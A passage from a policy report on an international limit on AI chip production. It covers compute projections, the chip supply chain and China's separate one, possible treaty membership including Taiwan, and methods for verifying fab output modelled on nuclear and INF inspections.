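Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that continued for three years, the largest three-month training run would need 8 million H100s. That would be 6% of the stock under a freeze on computing power and 17% under a halt. Enough chips would exist in either case, but getting them into one place would be harder, since the largest data centre holds only about 700,000 H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, also a small share of the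 total.

Developers of frontier models could also take over chips that other companies use now. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of the total then running. Many of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. Some chips have already changed hands this way. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself and that holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal gave Anthropic more computing power without requiring any new chips.

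A production limit would use up this room sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration with no limit, a 20% share grows to about 80% within five years if the two companies quadruple their compute annually while the world total triples. If they hold 20% of the 53 million H100-equivalents when production stops growing, they would need 42 million after one year and 170 million after two to keep quadrupling. The whole world would have only 119 million after two years, so their growth would have to slow before then, however much they were willing to pay.

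AI companies can often use the same chips for research or for serving users. If OpenAI had moved all the chips that served its users in 2025 to research, it would have roughly doubled its research compute. It would also have lost the income that pays for the chips, so no company would do this for long by choice. But a government that believed it was close to a decisive advance might order a company to do it.

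A limit on new chips would reduce the total use of AI before it prevented the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Developers would cut some low-value services and experiments long before they gave up their most important model. Parties that wanted to stop large runs would need to limit those runs directly.

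Limiting total use may still have some value. The number of chips determines how many copies of a model can work at once, whether they are answering customers, attacking computer networks or doing AI research. If the danger comes from millions of capable agents working simultaneously, a ceiling on total use addresses it more directly than a limit on training.

### If dangerous systems arrive soon

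Some critics think chip production policy matters little whether AI develops quickly or slowly. New fabs take years to build and start producing chips, so decisions made now will mostly affect chip supply near the end of the decade. If AI becomes dangerous before then, the policy comes too late. If AI develops slowly, the critics expect the models to spread everywhere and other countries to build up their own chip industries. In their view, a country's advantage would then depend on how well it uses AI rather than on whether it makes the chips.

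One reply is that a policy that had no effect until 2029 could still matter. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and much of that range falls after 2029. Defenders of export controls add that AI may speed up AI research, in which case a lead of two or three years in computing power could be decisive even if rivals eventually caught up.

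A production limit also takes effect faster than a policy of building factories, because it restricts plants that are already running. The effect would reach data centres within months. If the recent trend continues, 61% of the computing power that will exist at the end of 2027 will come from chips that have not yet been made, and for the end of 2028 the figure is 84%. Limiting production therefore matters even if dangerous systems are only two years away, provided that those systems need many more chips than exist today.

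The critics' argument about slow development is mostly about which country has the chips. They point out that buyers will find ways to move chips to wherever they earn the most, through smuggling or by renting them abroad. That is a serious problem for a country trying to keep chips from a rival, but less of one for a ceiling on world production, which holds the total down wherever the chips end up. Such movement does matter, though, if a chipmaking country stays outside the agreement.

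The objection applies most strongly to the negotiations themselves. If talks took two years and output kept growing 2.5-fold each year, a freeze would begin with a stock of about 340 million H100-equivalents and production of 206 million a year. If chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at about 1 billion, compared with 165 million under a freeze at the 2026 level. Scher and colleagues accept that there may be little time, and conclude that governments should have measures ready to adopt quickly once the political will exists.

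Negotiating faster would not help if existing chips were already enough to build a dangerous system. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will keep working as the computing power needed for a violation falls, but that hidden older chips will become harder to find. In that situation, the parties would have to control how existing chips are used, and a production limit would only keep down the number of chips that inspectors had to watch.

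## Who makes the chips and who would have to join

A production limit has to cover nearly all the factories that make AI chips, because buyers would otherwise turn to factories it doesn't cover. Outside China, supporters of a limit are largely right to be encouraged by how few such factories there are and how few companies supply them. China has built a second supply chain that is still small and partly dependent on foreign machines, but is growing quickly.

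### The producers at each step

The table lists EUV machines, which print the finest patterns, separately from older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

| Step | Main producers | Where most of the work happens | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon; Huawei and others in China | United States, China | One leader, many competitors |
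| Processor dies | TSMC; SMIC in China | Taiwan, China, some in the United States | One dominant supplier |
| Memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Three suppliers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; also ASE and Amkor | Taiwan | One leader, several possible entrants |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | Monopoly |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | One dominant supplier |
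| Other advanced machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | A few suppliers |

More companies compete in chip design than in any other step. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, estimated that Nvidia would hold about 70% of the AI chip market in 2025, according to EMSNow's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth*. Nvidia's big customers are now designing their own chips. TrendForce expected servers with these custom chips to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, the highest share since 2023, according to UDN's *研調：2026年全球AI server出貨年增逾28% ASIC類別占比擴大*. Google also sells its chips to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that Meta plans to deploy many more of its own chips in 2027.

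This spread matters less for a production limit than for a rule aimed at designers. The American newcomers mostly have TSMC make their chips, as Nvidia does. Inspectors would have more chip models to recognise, but no extra country would have to join.

No single supplier dominates memory, although two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American, but its main memory fabs are in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC's lead in packaging is probably easier to erode than its lead in making dies, since a packaging line doesn't need the most advanced lithography.

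The supply chain is most concentrated among the companies that equip the fabs. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that ASML makes every EUV machine and ships 90% of immersion DUV machines. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that ASML and the four other companies in the last row of the table hold 80–85% of the equipment market overall and the entire market for several kinds of advanced machine. These companies also depend on suppliers in one another's countries. ASML's machines use light sources from California, and CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) describes Germany as controlling the supply of optical systems.

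### China's separate supply chain

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Cambricon is a specialist competitor, and the internet companies Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance also have chip projects. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that Chinese chip suppliers will take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. TrendForce expects the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20% to 23%, and the share of foreign suppliers to fall from 34% to 21%.

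TrendForce later forecast that Chinese suppliers' share of China's high-end AI chip market would rise from 45% to nearly 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The two forecasts start from different figures for 2025 (66% and 45%), so they evidently cover different sets of products. Neither measures how many chips China makes, since Chinese suppliers' share also rises when Washington blocks a sale or Beijing discourages a purchase.

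Most of Huawei's chips now depend on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which has no EUV machines. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. SMIC prints 7-nanometre-class chips using immersion DUV machines and repeated patterning. These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so they cannot print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits the pattern for a layer into two or more coarser patterns and prints them in turn, with the lines of one falling between the lines of another.

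The extra work is expensive. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The institute estimates that a Chinese fab uses 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each added exposure can also introduce defects. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the institute cites costs 40–50% above TSMC's and yields as low as 20%, which would mean 12 working dies from a wafer with room for 60.

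SMIC can still make a lot of chips this way if the government covers the cost. Chinese companies probably bought about 90 suitable immersion machines from ASML in 2024. The institute calculates that these could sustain several million 7-nanometre wafers, a theoretical ceiling that assumes the machines never stop. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or about 540,000 a year, so lithography was not what limited SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a goal of 100,000 wafers a month after a fivefold expansion over two years, and says that Huawei is adding two fabs of its own.

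### How foreign machines keep reaching Chinese fabs

American, Dutch and Japanese export controls have slowed this expansion, but they differ in what they cover. According to McGuire, the United States bans all American tools from advanced Chinese fabs, while its allies ban only certain tools. Sales of the most advanced immersion machines are banned throughout China. CNAS explains that sales of slightly older ones are banned only to named companies, so other Chinese buyers can import them legally.

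A company on the American blacklist may be next door to one that is not. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described two SMIC buildings joined by an automated track that carries wafers between them. One building was blacklisted, while the other could still import machines for supposedly older processes.

Chinese engineers have also upgraded older machines after delivery. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that adapts DUV machines for repeated patterning, but the engineers reportedly kept developing their own ways to make 7-nanometre chips on ASML's equipment.

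Maintenance is harder to replace. ASML's machines need specialised servicing about every six months, and ASML still provides it in China. Without that servicing, McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running, and CNAS expects the fleet to deteriorate badly within a year. Both argue for tighter controls, and nobody has tested either prediction. In September 2026, The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* reported that the Senate's defence bill had incorporated the Match Act, which would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their rules with America's.

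Memory was a tighter limit than processor dies in 2025. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung had shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month after American controls were announced and before they were enforced.

Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. But they calculated that CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half its wafer capacity once it had the machines to convert its lines. The memory shortage may therefore last only a few years.

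China is further from making its own lithography machines. CNAS cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine, with commercial use expected in 2030 at the earliest, but adds that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. A year earlier, ASML's chief executive said China would need 10 to 15 years to match his company's best machines. A Chinese immersion DUV machine is closer, since SMIC is already testing one from the start-up Yuliangsheng. McGuire thinks a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably manage no better than a 90-nanometre process for now, which the industry first commercialised in 2004.

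### Why estimates of Chinese output differ

Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports the figure for Huawei's 2025 capacity that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* relays what Bloomberg's sources said about Huawei's internal plans. The Chinese website Guancha.cn published shipment figures, which Tom's Hardware reproduced in full. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast the combined output of all Chinese companies.

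| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips | 200,000 or fewer |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | Huawei's 910C only | About 300,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | All Ascend chips shipped | 805,000 |
| Guancha.cn | 2025 | Huawei's AI chip shipments | 812,000 |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Huawei's plan for the 910C | About 600,000 |
| DIGITIMES | 2026 | High-end accelerators from all Chinese companies | 2.12 million |

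SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg reportedly differ by 50% on Huawei's total production in 2025. They differ more on the 910C chip, where SemiAnalysis's estimate of 653,000 is more than double Bloomberg's.

The estimates disagree partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one, so the 805,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate contain about 1.46 million dies.

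The origin of the dies matters more. Huawei obtained a large stock from TSMC, in violation of American controls. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS, another Washington think tank, estimated the stock at more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues count over 2.9 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would make a million chips, or 750,000 if a quarter failed in packaging, as CSIS's industry sources said. An estimate of what Chinese fabs could produce would exclude all of these chips. That may partly explain why Kessler's number was low, although he was also defending the controls before Congress. Many of the accelerators described as Chinese in 2025 were assembled in China from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

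Definitions of a high-end chip also vary. DIGITIMES expected growth of 136% in 2026, which implies about 900,000 chips in 2025. Guancha.cn's figures for Chinese suppliers add up to 1.64 million, or 41% of the market. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports a similar share, citing the research firm IDC.

China's share looks even smaller when measured in computing power. DIGITIMES puts Chinese companies at about 13% of the world market in 2026. McGuire considers the best American chip five times as good as China's best. If that ratio applied to the average chip, 13% of the chips would provide about 3% of the computing power. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts China at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, the same as the IAPS figure. Its estimate includes only the chips China could make with its own supply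 of dies and memory, and it assumes that the export controls hold.

The plans for 2026 suggest that IFP and SemiAnalysis may have been too pessimistic about Chinese memory, though plans are weak evidence of output. Huawei is aiming for roughly 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September the company moved up the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

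The highest published estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is four times the lowest. Such differences would matter in negotiations because, if quotas followed present output, China would gain from the highest estimate of its production and the United States would have reason to argue for the lowest.

### The smallest workable membership

Taiwan, China, South Korea and the United States are probably the smallest group that could cover nearly all of today's AI chip output. Taiwan has most of the relevant fabs and packaging plants outside China. South Korea makes much of the memory, and Samsung runs a foundry there that could make more AI chips. The United States has TSMC's Arizona plant, Intel's fabs and the leading chip designers.

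| Members | What the limit would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most chips made outside China | Chinese output, and production that moves abroad |
| Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Nearly all output outside China, with its memory | Chinese output |
| The same three and China | Nearly all present output | New producers |
| The same four, Netherlands, Japan | Nearly all present output and most machines for new fabs | Producers that use Chinese machines |

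An agreement could leave China out only for a short time, even though China accounts for perhaps 3% of the world's computing power in new chips. Suppose the others froze their output at 32 million H100-equivalents a year while China started from 1 million and grew by 136% a year, the rate DIGITIMES expected for China's chip shipments in 2026. China would make 13 million after three years and 31 million after four, about as much as everyone else together. Chinese fabs may well fail to sustain that pace, but the other members could hardly count on that. The United States would be especially unlikely to accept a freeze that let its main rival catch up.

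The Netherlands and Japan make few AI chips, but other countries need their machines to make them. If the two sold advanced machines only to treaty members, a government that wanted a leading fab would have to join before building one. The treaty might also need Germany, which supplies optics for the machines. Japan could also become a producer, since the state-backed company Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. Packaging could spread to new countries faster than fabrication, for instance to Malaysia, which already packages many ordinary chips. A treaty would therefore need an easy way to admit new members, or it would gradually cover less of the world's production.

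### Taiwan's place in a treaty

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a member of the United Nations and cannot join most treaties. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and opposes any agreement that treats it as a state, so it would probably refuse to sign alongside Taiwan's government. Taiwan would refuse to let China sign on its behalf.

Diplomats have found ways to include Taiwan in international agreements without recognizing it as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, a few weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood. Nuclear inspection is a closer precedent. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, the year before it lost China's seat at the United Nations. It is no longer a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency still inspects the island's nuclear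 sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

A chip treaty could copy that arrangement. The United States would accept the legal obligation, Taiwan would pass matching rules at home, and an international inspectorate would get access to TSMC's plants through a separate agreement. The United States already has a lot of influence over what TSMC makes because the company relies on American machines and customers.

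Counting chips against the quota of the designer's home country, rather than the place where they are made, would also help. Otherwise Taiwan would need the largest quota in the world, and Beijing would have to approve a text granting it. If chips were counted by designer, most of TSMC's AI chips would fall under the American quota, and Taiwan would need only to provide access and records.

Many Taiwanese see the island's importance to the chip supply as a reason for other countries to defend it, and a ceiling on production might weaken that protection. Taiwan's government would also be wary of letting inspectors from China into its most valuable factories, so inspectors might have to come from third countries. Whatever its formal status, Taiwan could block the agreement by refusing to let inspectors in.

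### How long the supply chain will stay narrow

The narrow supply chain makes a limit most feasible against countries that have no advanced fabs today. Such a country would need machines from ASML and several American or Japanese companies, and those companies' engineers for years afterwards. No other supplier is likely to replace all of them before 2030. Until then, a few governments could probably prevent a new producer from emerging.

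The argument is much weaker for China. ASML's monopoly on EUV did not stop SMIC from making 7-nanometre-class chips, and the DUV machines SMIC uses are already in the country, though the lack of EUV keeps China's costs high and its yields low. The three foreign HBM makers have more influence over Chinese output in the short run, but that may last only until CXMT converts enough of its lines to HBM. Once China can make both the memory and the lithography machines, foreign suppliers can no longer hold down its output, and the limit will depend on China's consent. Chinese-made EUV machines might come into commercial use in 2030 at the earliest, or well into the 2030s if ASML's chief executive is right.

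Because there are few suppliers, inspectors would have fewer plants to visit, but Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands could each delay the agreement to win concessions, even if it was willing to join. The Dutch government would have a great deal to bargain over, because ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024.

The concessions China seeks in return for joining might widen the supply chain. Former American officials say that in May 2024 Chinese negotiators tied progress on AI safety to the removal of export controls. The Korea Times reports that they did not raise the controls in the AI talks of September 2026, perhaps because Beijing had become more confident in its own industry. China would be asked for more under a production limit than in those talks, since the limit could fix its output far below America's. If the United States and its allies offered advanced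 chipmaking machines in return for China's signature, they would give up their main means of slowing Chinese production should the agreement later fail.

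## Checking output at declared factories

Once the main chipmaking countries had joined, inspectors would have to confirm that each factory made only what its owner reported. Few proposals go into detail on this. Of the six proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that would track chip production, only two would send inspectors into factories. A full system would combine checks that several studies propose separately and follow the chips from the wafer to the data centre.

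### Declarations and the baseline inspection

Each government would first list the plants on its territory that make AI dies or HBM, or that package them into accelerators. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a registry in which chipmakers and fabs report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Plants would also have to report their machines, yields and stocks of unfinished wafers, dies and memory. If a plant left 50,000 dies out of its first stock report, it could package them a year later without creating any discrepancy in its wafer records.

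The declaration has to define where a plant ends. If a treaty treated linked buildings like SMIC's as separate sites, one building could start wafers and another could finish them uncounted. Patel and colleagues also warned that a machine delivered to a warehouse can later go into any fab. Inspectors would need access to every building that shares an owner, a warehouse or a wafer track with a declared fab.

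An international team would then walk through the plant and compare it with the declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the floor area and the number of lithography machines to estimate the plant's maximum output. Suppose a fab has six EUV machines, each of which can expose 150 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and every wafer needs 20 exposures. The fab can finish at most 27,000 wafers a month (6 × 150 × 600 ÷ 20). If it declares 22,000, it could be hiding at most 5,000 a month.

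A machine missing from the factory's declared equipment list would be the clearest sign that the declaration is false. Inspectors could compare the machines they find with the delivery records of ASML and the other suppliers, and repeat the comparison whenever the factory expands.

### Following wafers through the fab

Fabs already keep an electronic record of each wafer's path through the plant. The lithography machines' records are the most useful for counting AI chips. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates used to print its circuit, and the machines log which mask they used. Inspectors who knew which masks belonged to AI chips could count the wafers printed with them without studying the circuit.

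The plant controls its own logs, so inspectors would need an independent count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that continuous video of key machines could work for chips much as it does for nuclear fuel. A sealed camera at one machine would show how many wafers passed through, and inspectors could compare the total with the plant's logs and its purchases of blank wafers.

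Suppose the plant bought 10,600 blank wafers and recorded 10,000 wafer starts. The gap may be innocent, because wafers break and engineers use some for experiments. But a cheating plant would exaggerate these same numbers, so plants should have to keep their broken and experimental wafers for inspection.

### Counting dies, memory and finished packages

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, or 600,000 dies in all. It declares a yield of 70%, but the true yield is 75%. The fab would then report 420,000 good dies while making 450,000, and it could send the other 30,000 to a hidden programme every month.

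Inspectors could not easily spot the lie from the yield itself, since both figures are normal for large dies. In the simplest model, yield depends on the die's area and on the density of fatal defects:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

For a die of 814 mm², the size of the H100's, a yield of 70% implies about 31 fatal defects per wafer, and a yield of 75% implies about 25. Comparing the AI dies with smaller chips made on the same process would not help much, because a 100 mm² phone chip would have a yield of 96% or 97% at these defect densities.

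Counting at later stages gives a much better check. The figures below assume that each accelerator uses one die and six HBM stacks and that 5% of packages fail.

| Item, per month | Implied by the declaration | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies | 420,000 | 450,000 |
| Scrapped dies | 180,000 | 150,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 2,520,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Finished packages that work | 399,000 | 427,500 |

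The plant has to show inspectors 180,000 scrapped dies, but it has only 150,000. Even if the inspectors weighed the scrap instead of counting it, using scales accurate only to 1%, the plant could hide no more than about 1,800 dies a month this way.

The plant could get round the count by adding 30,000 dummy dies to the scrap, or by labelling good dies as scrap and collecting them later. Either way, one in six of the scrapped dies would not be what the plant claimed. Inspectors who tested 20 at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one such die.

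Some genuine rejects are also worth stealing. An H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia's main version uses 132, so that dies with a few defects can still be sold. A die with 120 working blocks would be rejected for that version but could do about 90% as much arithmetic as one with 132. Inspectors should therefore watch the plant destroy its scrap.

The memory count relies on a different company, often in a different country. If the plant packaged its hidden dies in the usual way, it would need another 180,000 HBM stacks a month, which would appear in the memory makers' delivery records. To avoid detection, the plant would need either an accomplice at a memory maker or an undeclared stockpile. The 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese companies had bought by 2025 would supply a hidden line of this size for six years, so the opening declaration should include memory stockpiles.

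At the packaging plant, inspectors would count finished accelerators and failures. A company that reported its die yield honestly might instead try to hide good accelerators by reporting them as packaging failures. It would then have to show inspectors the failed packages, each containing a die and six memory stacks.

A gap of five percentage points is large enough to justify all this counting. The hidden dies would make 28,500 working accelerators a month. If each matched an H100, the plant would have 64,000 in about ten weeks, which could repeat the largest known training run in three months.

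### What nuclear accounting can teach

The method comes from nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts. For each part of a plant, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be zero, but measurements are never perfect, so the IAEA sets an amount whose loss it must not miss. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Between visits, cameras and numbered seals show whether anyone has moved the material.

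Accounting works best when the material comes in separate items. Fuel reaches a typical power reactor in numbered assemblies, which inspectors can count. At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the material flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount inspectors must be able to detect. Even an honest operator can lose track of material. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up as residue inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan.

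Inspectors can count finished accelerators exactly, as they count nuclear fuel assemblies. Untested wafers are more like plutonium in solution, because nobody yet knows how many working dies they hold. Chip inspectors have one advantage, since the number of dies printed on a wafer is fixed and the working and defective dies must add up to it. But they would have to start from the manufacturer's own test and definition of a working die, whereas IAEA inspectors can measure plutonium with the agency's instruments.

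The nuclear record is fairly encouraging for declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA's system. An earlier version repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, which accounting at declared plants cannot detect.

### Judging what a chip does

To count AI chips, inspectors must be able to recognise them. A metal lid usually covers the die in a finished package, and the circuits beneath have billions of parts too small to see. Die size gives a first indication. An H100 die nearly fills the largest area a lithography machine normally prints in one exposure, about 858 mm², while a phone processor takes up perhaps an eighth of that, so anyone looking at an uncut wafer could tell the two apart. But some processors for ordinary servers and network switches are also large, and a designer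 can divide an AI processor into several small dies.

Inspectors could connect a sample of chips to a test board and measure their speed at AI arithmetic. A manufacturer could defeat this test by limiting the chips' speed and removing the limit later. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards with firmware and drivers that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed the cards down. The company then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model.

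A more reliable test is to open a few chips and photograph their circuits under a microscope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that experts examine the design and then confirm that a small random sample of chips matches it. This is still hard to do thoroughly, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design files as an open research problem.

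The size of the sample depends on how much cheating inspectors want to catch. If a share f of the chips in a shipment are not what the label says, a random sample of n chips will include at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips labelled as network processors are really accelerators, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the share is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 tests. Inspectors could run 3,000 speed tests, but they could hardly take that many chips apart. They would have far fewer chips to test if large advanced dies counted towards the limit by default.

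### Watching the gates

American inspectors faced a similar problem at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile plant. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so inspectors had to confirm that the missiles leaving the plant were the permitted ones.

From 1988, up to 30 Americans at a time lived near the plant and monitored its exits day and night. Vehicles large enough to carry a missile had to leave through one gate, where inspectors could measure and weigh them. The inspectors could also patrol the perimeter to check for other ways out. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile's canister opened and inspect the contents. They later installed an x-ray machine, CargoScan, which scanned only enough of each missile to tell the two types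 apart, so that it didn't expose the whole design.

Soviet inspectors had matching rights at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty also banned. In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate CargoScan, the Soviet side moved missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans x-ray them. But monitoring at both plants continued until 2001, as the treaty had provided.

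Chip inspections could copy several features of this arrangement. Its inspectors stayed outside the production halls, a small team covered each plant, and the two sides agreed in advance on how to tell a permitted product from a banned one. Each government also had to accept the same inspections it demanded of the other.

The main difference is size. An SS-20 was more than 16 metres long, so inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. The 30,000 dies missing from the monthly count would take up about 19 litres, less than a carry-on suitcase. A fab also sends out wafers for dozens of customers every day, and under a production limit most of the AI chips would be legal. Gate checks could confirm that sealed shipments match their paperwork, but inspectors would still need the counts inside the plant.

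### Chip identities and chain of custody

To track an accelerator after it leaves the packaging plant, inspectors must be able to recognise it. A printed serial number is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart prefer an identity built into the chip, such as a secret cryptographic key. An inspector's computer would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with the key, and the computer would check the signature without learning the key. Another option is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that uses tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint.

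The plant would register each chip's identity during the final test. If an identity turned up in a data centre but not in the register, the plant would probably have made a chip without declaring it. If the same identity turned up in two places, someone would have copied it. Some chips, including the H100, already have a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable government with physical access to them.

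Shavit proposes a chain of custody for shipments between plants, in which the last holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. If a fab hands 400 wafers to a carrier and the packaging plant receives 396, the carrier has to explain the four missing wafers and the 240 dies on them, because it signed for all 400. The same rule applies to dies after cutting and to finished accelerators, until a final owner registers the chips in an international directory.

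Owners would then report resales and broken chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to check random samples. Individual buyers could be exempt while they hold only a small share of the chips. If an owner reported that a fire had destroyed thousands of chips, inspectors would investigate before removing them from the list.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies shows why governments could not leave this work to the manufacturers. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei had got round the American controls by obtaining thousands of advanced wafers through Bitmain and its affiliate Sophgo, both Chinese chip designers and TSMC customers. They blamed TSMC's weak checks on who would end up with the chips. The case came to light after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied doing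 business with Huawei.

Outsiders took a long time to see how large the diversion was. Patel and colleagues at first considered it small compared with Huawei's supply from SMIC. They later counted 2.9 million dies, which would be 36,000 to 48,000 wafers at 60 to 80 dies per wafer.

TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had made and shipped, but it was wrong about who would use them. A foundry that earns money from every order has little reason to check its customers closely. A treaty inspectorate counting dies at the fab would have included these dies in world production whatever name was on the order. It might still have counted them against the wrong country's quota if the false customer had been based in a different country from the real user.

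A chain of custody would have closed more of the gap. Sophgo would have had to say which plant was packaging the dies, where the memory came from and which data centres had the finished accelerators. Inspectors could have asked to see them within months of the first delivery. Huawei could have evaded these checks only with false records at every stage, and inspectors would have compared those records with chips they could count.

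### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers would resist many of these checks. A fab's machine settings are among its most valuable secrets, and the wafers carry its customers' unreleased designs. The yield is also sensitive, because rivals could use it to estimate costs and customers to bargain over prices. Wasil and colleagues list the threat to intellectual property among the main drawbacks of fab inspections.

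Governments dealt with a similar problem at plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, whose designs are closely guarded. In 1983 several governments agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could make a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. Most measuring takes place where uranium enters and leaves the plant. At a fab, inspectors could likewise count blank wafers, finished wafers and scrap at the entrances and exits of the production line. They could enter the line only to check that no one had added machines or opened a new exit.

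Inspectors can also use instruments that reveal only what they need to know. A camera could count wafers without recording the machine's display, and a test board could report only whether a chip exceeds the treaty's speed threshold. Both sides would have to examine such devices beforehand, since the host would worry about spying and the inspectors about rigged results. For data centres, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already allows more automated checks and less physical access at the most sensitive sites.

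Production logs could stay at the plant. Each evening the plant would send inspectors a hash of the day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Months later, inspectors would pick a few days at random, read those logs on site and check them against the hashes. The plant could not rewrite a log undetected after learning which days had been chosen, and inspectors would never see the other logs. Shavit proposes hashes for records of AI training, and the technique works for any file. Hashes would not stop a plant from entering false figures in the first place, so inspectors would still need the cameras and physical counts.

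### What is ready now

Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop. The table also includes two judgements by Baker and colleagues, who write mainly about checking how chips are used.

| Method | Assessment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and stock audits in fabs | High feasibility, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
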